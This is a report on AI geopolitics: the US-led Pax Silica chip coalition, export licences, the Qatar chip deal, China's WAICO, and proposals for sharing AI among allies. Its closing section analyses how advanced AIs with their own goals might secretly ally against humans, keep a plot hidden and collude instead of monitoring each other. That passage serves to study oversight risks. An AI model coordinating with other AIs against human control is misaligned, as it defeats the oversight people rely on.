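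The UAE, India, Qatar and Sweden joined later. Ten more members, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a second summit in late June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Tug-of-War*.

The Atlantic Council thinks the State Department chose members more for what they can supply than earlier American initiatives did.

| Member | What it brings |
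|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea | Chip manufacturing |
| Netherlands | ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips |
| Australia and Kazakhstan | Critical minerals |
| India | Engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals |
| Britain and Israel | Specialised chip design |
| Qatar and the UAE | Energy and state investment funds |
| Singapore | A communications hub and a regional base for American companies |
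| Sweden | Equipment for 5G networks |

The United States leads in AI models and chip design but relies on other countries for much of the rest. This reliance gives it a reason to keep its promises, as with Intelsat, at least until it can replace what its partners supply.

Minerals are the coalition's weakest point. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94% of sintered permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة*, an opinion column in the UAE's Al Bayan. The Atlantic Council doubts that Australia and India alone can meet the members' mineral needs.

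The same column describes what the UAE contributed before it joined. In October 2025 an Emirati state fund, ADQ, put $600 million into a $1.8 billion minerals consortium whose partners include a US government finance agency. Emirati companies also run ports around the world. The columnist hopes these contributions will give the country a say in the rules, which customers don't normally get.

Members receive less definite benefits. They get help with buying American AI, which the State Department calls a "concierge" service, and access to shared investment projects. In March 2026 the department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Public records did not show how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

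On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's text. The signatories agreed that they should protect, among other things, materials, knowledge and means of production that would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. They called this a "shared endeavor" and planned five working groups, on subjects ranging from supply chains to security.

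The declaration is therefore mainly an agreement to prevent leakage. The United States did not promise to keep supplying chips or models, and the other signatories did not promise to help if China cut off a member's minerals. Signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis.

Even so, the list of signatories suggests that dropping the tiers made diplomacy easier. Of the nine partners that signed, five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the middle tier of the Biden framework. They might have signed anyway, since many already had close ties with Washington.

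### New licences for partners

On 19 November, four days after Singapore signed the declaration, the United States put into effect a BIS rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to be diverted to someone else. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if they report the chips they receive.

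The rule also affects two other signatories, the UAE and Israel. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that exporters now need a licence for the UAE unless they deal only with organisations that the United States has already approved. Israeli chip designers cannot get the "authorized" status that would let factories release their advanced chips without a licence, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate "approved" status.

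The rule's main purpose is to close a gap in the controls on China. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other states under an arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", American export law's measure of computing power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between sites.

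If a data centre starts serving such customers after the sale, its operator needs a licence, and operators already serving them have 90 days to get one. BIS threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

These measures give the leader some control over goods it has already handed over. But the United States cannot switch off a chip in Singapore the way it could cut off access to a model. It has to discover misuse and then threaten to withhold the next shipment, which works only if the recipient still wants more chips.

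On 23 November the Commerce Department announced its agreement with Qatar. The department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 will go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

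The split reduces the risk for the United States. If relations broke down, Qatar could seize the American-run data centres, but it would lose the staff who run them and the supply of replacement parts. Qatar could more easily keep using QAI's own chips. The checks on remote access matter because QAI could exceed the new threshold for Chinese customers by renting out fewer than 1,000 of its 100,000 chips.

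Spreading deliveries over about two years also lets the department stop them if Qatar breaks the terms. Even after the last delivery, Qatar will probably want newer chips.

### Sales and security

American officials give both commercial and strategic reasons for these programmes. The announcement on Qatar mentions tens of billions of dollars in chip exports and a $2.4 billion American trade surplus with Qatar in 2025, but it does not name any rival that Qatar is supposed to help resist. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, the export programme aims to help American companies win business from Chinese ones such as Huawei.

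The terms are better evidence of motive than the speeches. A government that cared only about sales, or only about security, would accept some of the terms and reject others.

| Term | Does it help sales? | Does it help security? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 51% American content in hardware | Yes | Hardly, since Japanese or Dutch parts would be as safe |
| No suppliers from countries of concern | Yes, by excluding competitors | Yes |
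| Preference for buyers who might otherwise choose suppliers from countries of concern | Yes | Yes |
| Licence exemption for American companies in Singapore and similar markets | Yes | Yes, if American operators are easier to supervise |
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | No | Yes |
| Exemption from those limits for shopping and social media recommendations | Yes | No |

Only terms that serve sales but not security, or the reverse, can be evidence of which motive mattered. The content rule and the exemption for recommendation systems suggest that sales matter for their own sake. The limits on renting suggest that security matters too, because American chipmakers lose customers under them. Security did not always take priority. The Hindustan Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been reluctant to close loopholes because he feared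 angering Beijing during trade talks.

The mixture of motives affects how much loyalty the programmes can win. A customer that pays full price owes the seller nothing, although it may come to depend on the seller. Qatar is buying its chips, not receiving them as a gift as allies did under Lend-Lease, and it has also promised large investments in the United States. An arrangement that profits both sides may still last longer than gratitude would. It gives both governments a reason to avoid a quarrel, but does not by itself commit Qatar to side with the United States in a dispute with China.

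### China's organisation and the draft letter

In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. WAICO deals with standards, regulation and help for countries building up their AI skills, while Pax Silica deals with physical supplies. AI Central points out that a country can join both without formally contradicting itself.

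Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and became a founding member of WAICO the next month. Its government hoped that Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing. Joining both was an easy hedge, because neither organisation had asked its members for much.

Some American officials wanted governments to choose between Pax Silica and conflicting initiatives. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. That statement is looser than Pax Silica and commits its signatories only to a "shared vision". Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the draft's central line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Officials wrote, without naming China, that governments could not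 combine Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

An American official told Reuters that it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*).

Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first. The draft is therefore evidence of what some officials wanted in August, but it does not show that governments had to answer such a demand. The San Francisco Declaration, which came three months later, has no clause against joining WAICO. Kazakhstan did not sign the declaration, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica.

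The Chinese embassy in Washington said that such actions would "stifle global AI advances". *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the trade specialist Li Yong, who accuses Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" across the world market. He presents China's open models as a public good, a form of competitive shaming that the superpowers also used over nuclear reactors.

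Few countries belonged to both Pax Silica and China's new organisation. This reassured a person familiar with the American position, who took it as a sign that most Pax Silica members had declined to back China's organisation. But the small overlap is weak evidence of that, because the organisation was in its first month and some of those governments may have been waiting to see what it would do.

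Kazakhstan would also be awkward to expel because it has minerals the coalition needs, which gives it some of the leverage Pakistan had in the 1980s. The threat in the draft letter would be more convincing against a member with less to offer, but the United States would also gain less from that member's loyalty.

### Losing access to American models

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its most capable models so they can find and fix security flaws in important software. On 2 June 2026, the company opened the project to European bodies. On 12 June, according to AI Central, BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone except American nationals. BIS cited national security. The restriction lasted about 18 days.

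The order did not distinguish between allies and rivals, so any European organisation using those models would have lost access to them, along with everyone else outside the United States.

In this case, recipients lost access without having done anything wrong, so being more loyal would not have protected them. If that happens often, keeping access becomes a weaker reason to stay loyal. Most arguments about revocable access assume instead that the leader withdraws it as punishment or threatens to do so as blackmail.

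The order also came from the government, not the company that had granted the access. A foreign body's agreement with Anthropic does not bind BIS. Roosevelt's atomic promises to Britain did not bind Congress either, but access to an AI model can end faster because no one has to pass a law or recall a shipment.

Some evidence suggests that customers responded by hedging, although it comes from American firms. AI Central reports that on OpenRouter, a service through which companies can use many models, Chinese models' share of use by American firms rose from about 11% before February to more than 30% in a typical later week, with a peak of 46%. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the suspension.

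Price probably explains much of this. Leading Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the best American ones for the same amount of text, and Lindy expected to save millions of dollars. The comparison also starts before February, so some of the rise may have come before the June order. Companies that use OpenRouter can switch models easily, unlike a government that has built its tax or health system around one supplier. To measure the effect of the suspension, researchers would need to compare the weeks just before and just after 12 June, for customers inside and outside the United States.

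European governments do not seem to have turned away from the United States at once. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at the summit in late June, when the suspension was probably still in force. They may have seen the suspension as a separate matter, or may already have agreed to join. They may also have thought membership would give them more influence over the next decision of this kind.

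### Models that nobody can withdraw

China's open-weight models reach countries that have joined neither coalition. Because anyone can download the models, China's rivals benefit too. In July 2026, 179 American start-ups asked the White House to preserve their access to them.

Chinese open-weight models appeal to a recipient that has just lost access to an American model, because a downloaded model keeps working even if relations with China collapse. But the recipient still depends on China for the next version, and Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights.

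How much protection this gives depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. If the gap is six months, a government that loses access to an American model can fall back on an open model about as good as the American one was six months earlier. That would be enough to keep a tax office running, but perhaps not to defend a power grid against an attacker with the newest model. A narrow gap weakens any threat to cut off access and makes a cut-off less frightening for allies. Stanciuc describes a cheap Chinese model as closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI in cost and capability. She suspects that Washington is turning to geopolitics because its commercial lead is shrinking.

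American executives disagree about what to do. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity signed an open letter in July defending open-weight development, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for tighter restrictions, arguing that Chinese models could contribute to military power or to biological and cyber attacks. Both positions fit the companies' business interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free ones.

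### Sovereign AI with American parts

Many recipients want AI that they control themselves, usually called "sovereign AI". Qatar has QAI, and the UAE is working with American partners to develop a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned five gigawatts of power. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, welcomed the San Francisco Declaration with the phrase "Collaborative Sovereignty". Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* explains the phrase as countries working together to protect their technology while depending less on outside suppliers.

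Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, said in February 2026 that American AI exports should support partners' sovereign ambitions. But the export programme supports packages that Americans lead and largely own, and BIS decides who gets the chips. A country that builds a national AI company this way may therefore still need American permission to expand it.

That may be a reasonable compromise for both sides. A government with its own data centres, engineers and data may be more willing to rely on American supplies for the rest, as Britain was once it had its own nuclear bomb. If so, sovereign AI makes a coalition easier to hold together.

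Selling chips could also make leaving easier, because American hardware makes China's free models more useful to the buyer. The chips can run models from either country, and the published summary of the Qatar agreement does not specify which ones QAI may use. If the United States suspended access to its models again, QAI could run a Chinese one on its American chips.

So far no recipient has had to accept a serious loss to stay on the American side. Kazakhstan would face a small test if Washington insisted that it leave WAICO. It would have to weigh American investment against its relations with China, and other members could see from its choice how much it valued the coalition. Even then, Kazakhstan would be choosing between two memberships in peacetime, with no Chinese threat to its territory.

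## Arguments about an AI leader sharing with a coalition

The AI-sharing programmes of 2025 and 2026 were not designed for a case in which the AI leader might soon be able to dominate everyone else. Writers who consider that case combine facts about who controls chips, electricity and talent today with forecasts of what AI will do in a few years. Most of their disagreements come from the forecasts.

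### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a plan in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, build it quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use their lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. He hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually feel isolated enough to accept the same bargain.

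Amodei returned to the plan in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a coalition that shares supply chains among its members, excludes adversaries and tightens controls on chip exports. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai adds that members would coordinate how they govern AI risks.

The plan's urgency comes from Amodei's forecast, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" will exist if AI keeps improving with computing power for another year or two. Anthropic said in an earlier statement on the Paris AI summit that this could happen by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Amodei likens a country with such AI fighting one without it to marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

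The evidence supports part of this argument. AI capabilities have risen with computing power for over a decade, and Amodei cites the cyber risks of his company's Claude Mythos Preview model as proof that AI now matters for national security. But even if a model can threaten banks and power grids, a coalition a few months ahead might not be able to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. The comparison with swordsmen also assumes that the opponent has no comparable AI, but China makes models that American firms choose to use.

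Amodei also assumes that democracies would use this power better than autocracies, but he warns that a government could keep itself in power with automated drones that obey orders human soldiers might refuse. According to The Decoder, he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A coalition that equips ten governments has to trust all ten, and whoever wins their next elections, to show that restraint.

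The offer to the wider circle of countries is mostly what Justen calls benefit-sharing, so it might win their support without making them much more useful against a threat.

### Spreading the data centres

In *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) propose that the United States and other democracies spread AI data centres across their territories, as a loose network with no formal organisation. In 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, compared with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. The three researchers think the United States cannot keep building at its current pace alone. AI data centres may need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, equal to about 8% of the American grid's present capacity, and local opposition to new sites is growing.

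They built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. Its main finding is that delay costs more than expensive electricity.

| Change | Cost to an American data centre over its life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million, or 5.5% of its value |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing three-fifths of it | $172 million |

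A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. By these figures, an American company that built in Germany instead of at home would lose roughly $800 million per 100 megawatts from the delay alone.

If companies choose by profit, they will mostly build data centres in the United States and the Gulf, which makes the coalition harder to build. The Carnegie researchers therefore want allies to speed up permits and grid connections, and suggest that export rules could direct chips to members. They also warn against relying too much on the Gulf states, which have close ties to China. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. In the model, a prolonged war would move the UAE from first place to sixth.

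The model estimates returns on investment, mostly from public data, and assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere. It does not estimate whether an ally with data centres would stay loyal. That part of the case rests on a judgement about democracies, and the paper gives a reason for caution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a bloc hosting even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power could do real harm by threatening to take it offline. They present this as an attraction for host countries, but it is also a reason for the United States to keep its most important clusters at home.

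### A joint project led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a single partnership of allied governments and companies to train the most advanced models. The paper's main analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads. Allies in that programme belong to tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft.

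The AI clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Members could use the models remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights. The American government would probably make the final decisions, and allies that objected could leave.

The paper compares this project with a private one and a purely American one. In the author's judgement, the allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second for security and last for feasibility. On peacefulness, the paper argues that with allies inside the project, an American president would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack in secret, so a rival would have less to fear. Including allies also increases the risk of espionage, which the paper would counter with strict vetting and physical security run by the American security services.

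One economic argument for the project has weakened. In 2024 the paper suggested that the cost of computing clusters might strain or exceed what companies could afford, so it would help if allied governments shared it. But according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the biggest American technology companies expected to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026. Allies' money is therefore less useful to the United States than it seemed, though their chip factories are as useful as before.

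### A project without the leader

Countries that the United States leaves out could pool their own resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) discusses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills but too few resources to reach the frontier alone. Such a country can adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent, or limit its use of them and become weaker. The paper proposes that these countries instead develop models together, and cites as precedents Airbus, Intelsat and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

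One of the blueprint's stronger arguments is about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who emigrated long ago, so a project might try to attract these researchers but would not necessarily find them easy to hire.

The evidence on computing power is much less favourable. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues counted on Europe having five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction had not begun and that the European Commission had delayed its formal call for proposals. By December 2025, a single OpenAI site in Texas was already running an estimated 100,000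 newer Nvidia chips.

The bridge powers would also need American-designed chips, so Washington could slow their project by refusing export licences. Abecassis and colleagues hope that better algorithms and a narrower focus can make up for some of the gap. Even if the project never reached the frontier, it could give members a fallback if they lost access to American models, as happened in June 2026. Providing that fallback seems a more realistic aim than matching the leader.

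Proposals modelled on Intelsat would include the United States and give it most of the votes. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would have nearly 90% of them even if every country except China joined, so its partners would need a rule that major decisions require some of their support. They would also need something they could withhold from the United States, since it can run AI models without them.

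| Proposal | What members would get | Present fact behind it | Forecast or judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Chips and supplies for allies, benefits for a wider circle | Democracies control most of the advanced chip supply chain | AI will soon give its leaders military dominance |
| Compute coalition | Data centres on their own soil | Limits on power and sites in the United States | Hosts will gain influence and stay aligned |
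| US-led joint project | Access to shared models, perhaps copies | Allies make essential chips and equipment | Allies will accept American control, and security will hold |
| Bridge-power project | Jointly developed models | Skilled researchers and some public supercomputers | Better algorithms can offset much less computing power |

### Whether a coalition should race at all

The physicist Tegmark argues that racing ahead as a coalition, which Amodei calls the "entente" strategy, is flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A coalition that beats China to very advanced AI gains nothing if it cannot control that AI. Sharing with allies does not help with that problem, and the competition may make it worse.

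In an example with invented numbers, a coalition that doesn't race has a 60% chance of building such AI first and an 80% chance of controlling it if it does, so its chance of doing both is 48%. If racing raises the chance of being first to 90% but cuts the chance of control to 50%, the chance of both falls to 45%. If racing cuts the chance of control only to 70%, the chance of both rises to 63%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much speed reduces control, which nobody has measured for AI of this kind.

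Amodei accepts that serious risks from AI acting on its own may be close. He wants independent testers to examine powerful models and governments to have the power to block them, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to progress faster relative to their rivals, not the whole industry to speed up. They argue that a clear lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners. Both replies assume that the coalition will use some of its lead to be more cautious, but it could just as easily use the lead to try to get further ahead.

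Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* explains why the size of the lead matters. A developer that has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe can wait only if nobody else will catch up in that time. A safety method may also slow the AI down, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, and only a developer that is well ahead could accept that. The more teams there are near the frontier, the more likely one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

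Bostrom's 2017 argument was about releasing code and research to everyone, but it also applies to sharing with allies. An ally adds another team if it uses shared know-how to start its own frontier project, but not if it hosts a data centre for an American company. The argument therefore favours sharing access or hosting over sharing the know-how to train frontier models. A joint project could even reduce the number of teams if existing developers merged into it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes for a late stage.

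Keeping the number of teams small has a drawback. Bostrom thinks openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of advanced AI, but would also make it harder for any single authority to solve problems that require everyone's cooperation, such as stopping the spread of a cheap and destructive weapon. A coalition might keep a lead without giving one government control of it, but only if its members have a real say. In the American-led project, members would mostly have the right to be consulted and to leave.

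Bostrom also points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power and data determine who is ahead. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so sharing algorithms with allies might hurt it less than it fears, even if some leaked. This advantage would shrink if an algorithm allowed much smaller clusters to compete. He thinks the case for openness is clearest when it means sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a project's plans and goals.

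### The countries outside the coalition

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that AI's worst dangers, such as an AI-designed disease or a system beyond human control, would threaten the coalition's members and non-members alike. Rules against these dangers need inspectors wherever the risks arise, and governments are more likely to obey rules that they helped to write. A coalition of like-minded states doesn't provide inspectors in non-member states or give those states a part in writing the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, by contrast, were designed to include rivals as well as friends.

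The strength of this objection depends on what the coalition is for. Allies can resist a military threat without the consent of countries outside the alliance, but they cannot prevent someone in an excluded country from misusing a powerful model unless that country cooperates or they coerce it. Amodei wants the coalition to do both, so the objection counts against the part of his plan that deals with shared risks.

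Ryan wants the United Nations to start work on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks helping to set the standards. A body with broad membership could then certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits verification is hard. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft.

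A coalition might still be a useful first step towards a wider agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that the allied project could share some of its test results with adversaries and later admit inspectors. The nuclear precedent gives this some support, since suppliers used access to reactors to get countries to accept inspections. But a rival would have to trust a project whose purpose included staying ahead of it.

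### Why the leader might keep everything

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a leading project can hoard its technology while buying other projects' technology or getting it through spying. It then has everything its competitors know as well as its own discoveries, so its lead can grow even if everyone else shares freely.

How much an AI leader gains by keeping its advances secret depends on its share of the field's progress. Suppose the whole field makes 100 units of progress a year, everyone starts at the same level, and nothing leaks from the leader. If the leader produces 10 units a year and copies the other 90, after five years it has 500 units and the others have 450. The others would need about seven more months to reach 500. If the leader produces half of all progress, it still has 500 units after five years, but the others have only 250 and would need five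 more years to reach 500.

A leader's strategy of copying others while keeping its own work secret fails if the others share among themselves and stop the leader copying. A leader that produces 10 of the 100 units made each year would then have only 50 after five years, while the others would have 450. Even a leader that produces half the total would only match them. Secrecy may also put off good researchers, who like to publish. Bostrom thought in 2017 that this gave companies a strong reason to be open. But Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI companies now rely on trade secrets, so the disadvantages of secrecy seem bearable.

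Kokotajlo's argument applies best to ideas such as algorithms, because a spy can copy them but cannot steal a working chip industry. China has spent decades trying to build its own advanced chip supply chain, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its AI chip production in 2025 equaled only 1% to 4% of American production. The United States itself relies on Taiwan and other partners for chip factories and equipment.

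The United States depends less on allies for energy and capital than for chips and chipmaking equipment. Power shortages slow American projects, but companies can install gas turbines, and American technology companies already finance most of the AI boom. Allies with spare electricity or large investment funds can make building cheaper or faster, but allies that make essential chips and equipment can stop it, at least until the United States can replace them.

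### What recipients could demand in time

Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests a deal in which allies supply chips in exchange for access to the best American AI. The United States could end that access within minutes, whereas an allied embargo would not stop chips already delivered from working. If data centres replace their chips every four years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, about a quarter of the chips would be due for replacement in the first year of an embargo, and the owners could keep running them.

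Countries also cannot stockpile AI capability the way they stockpile oil, because old models fall behind. The deal is therefore safest for the allies while the United States still needs their next shipment. If US AI became good enough to design and run a replacement supply chain, the allies would lose that protection. Both the timing and the claim that the United States would then be strong enough to ignore the consequences are forecasts.

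The allies could ask for several things before then:

- Data centres on their own soil, which they could tax, inspect and, in a crisis, seize.
- Copies of the model weights, held by licensed organisations in each country, so that a cut-off would leave them with the last version.
- A say in the most important training runs, through chips that start work only after every party has approved the job cryptographically. This would be less drastic than the kill switches that Forethought discusses, but engineers have not yet built such controls into the best chips.

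Each of these would also let a disloyal ally do more damage, so the United States would probably offer the strongest guarantees only to the suppliers it cannot replace.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, has urged them to build up assets that the leading countries need. The advice makes sense, but few countries can build a company as essential as ASML in time. Even those with strong assets may hesitate to use them as leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American protection against China. A threat to withhold chips would be hard to believe if carrying it out might mean losing that protection.

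Timing is also difficult for allies. They may have little left to bargain with if they wait until decisive advantage looks close, but pressing too early gives the United States more reason to bring chip production home, a move it is already subsidising.

### When the factions are AI systems

The same questions arise if several advanced AI systems have goals of their own. Bostrom doubts that many AIs, built by different developers, would keep each other in check, as some people hope. Competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet. He compares people in a world of many AIs to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a strong power but could not be sure of choosing well.

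AIs with different goals might ally against humans if each expected a share of control to be worth more than whatever humans would allow it. They would also need to agree on a plan without people noticing. These conditions may hold, but they are not enough, because the strongest AI would have a reason to expel the others once humans had lost control, just as the leader of a human coalition might after victory. A weaker AI that foresaw this would do better to stay out of the plot or report it.

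The argument therefore needs a solution to the commitment problem. Bostrom suggests that AIs might coordinate in ways that people can't, and cites work on programs that can read each other's source code. Such a program can cooperate when it can prove that the other will do the same. But today's AI models consist of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can prove from them how a model will behave. AIs might develop better methods, or jointly build a successor whose goals each had checked. Either approach would require them to detect deception by another capable AI.

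A plot is also harder to keep secret when more AIs are involved. If each AI independently had a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 60% with ten AIs and about 8% with fifty. People could lower these chances by rewarding any AI that reported a plot, provided the AIs believed they would receive the reward.

But the AIs may not be independent. Developers who share code and algorithms may produce very similar systems, and Bostrom warns that the systems could all have the same flaw. Near-identical AIs might also have the same goals and predict each other's choices well, so they would need much less trust to cooperate. A leader that gives all its allies the same model should therefore not rely on the copies to monitor each other.

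No experiment has tested this argument on AIs close to the relevant level of capability. The far simpler learning agents that Hughes and colleagues trained formed alliances only with the help of contracts or a partner that reliably returned gifts. More capable AIs may not need such help. If they learn to verify each other's intentions by inspecting weights, people with the same methods could find out which AIs were planning to defect.
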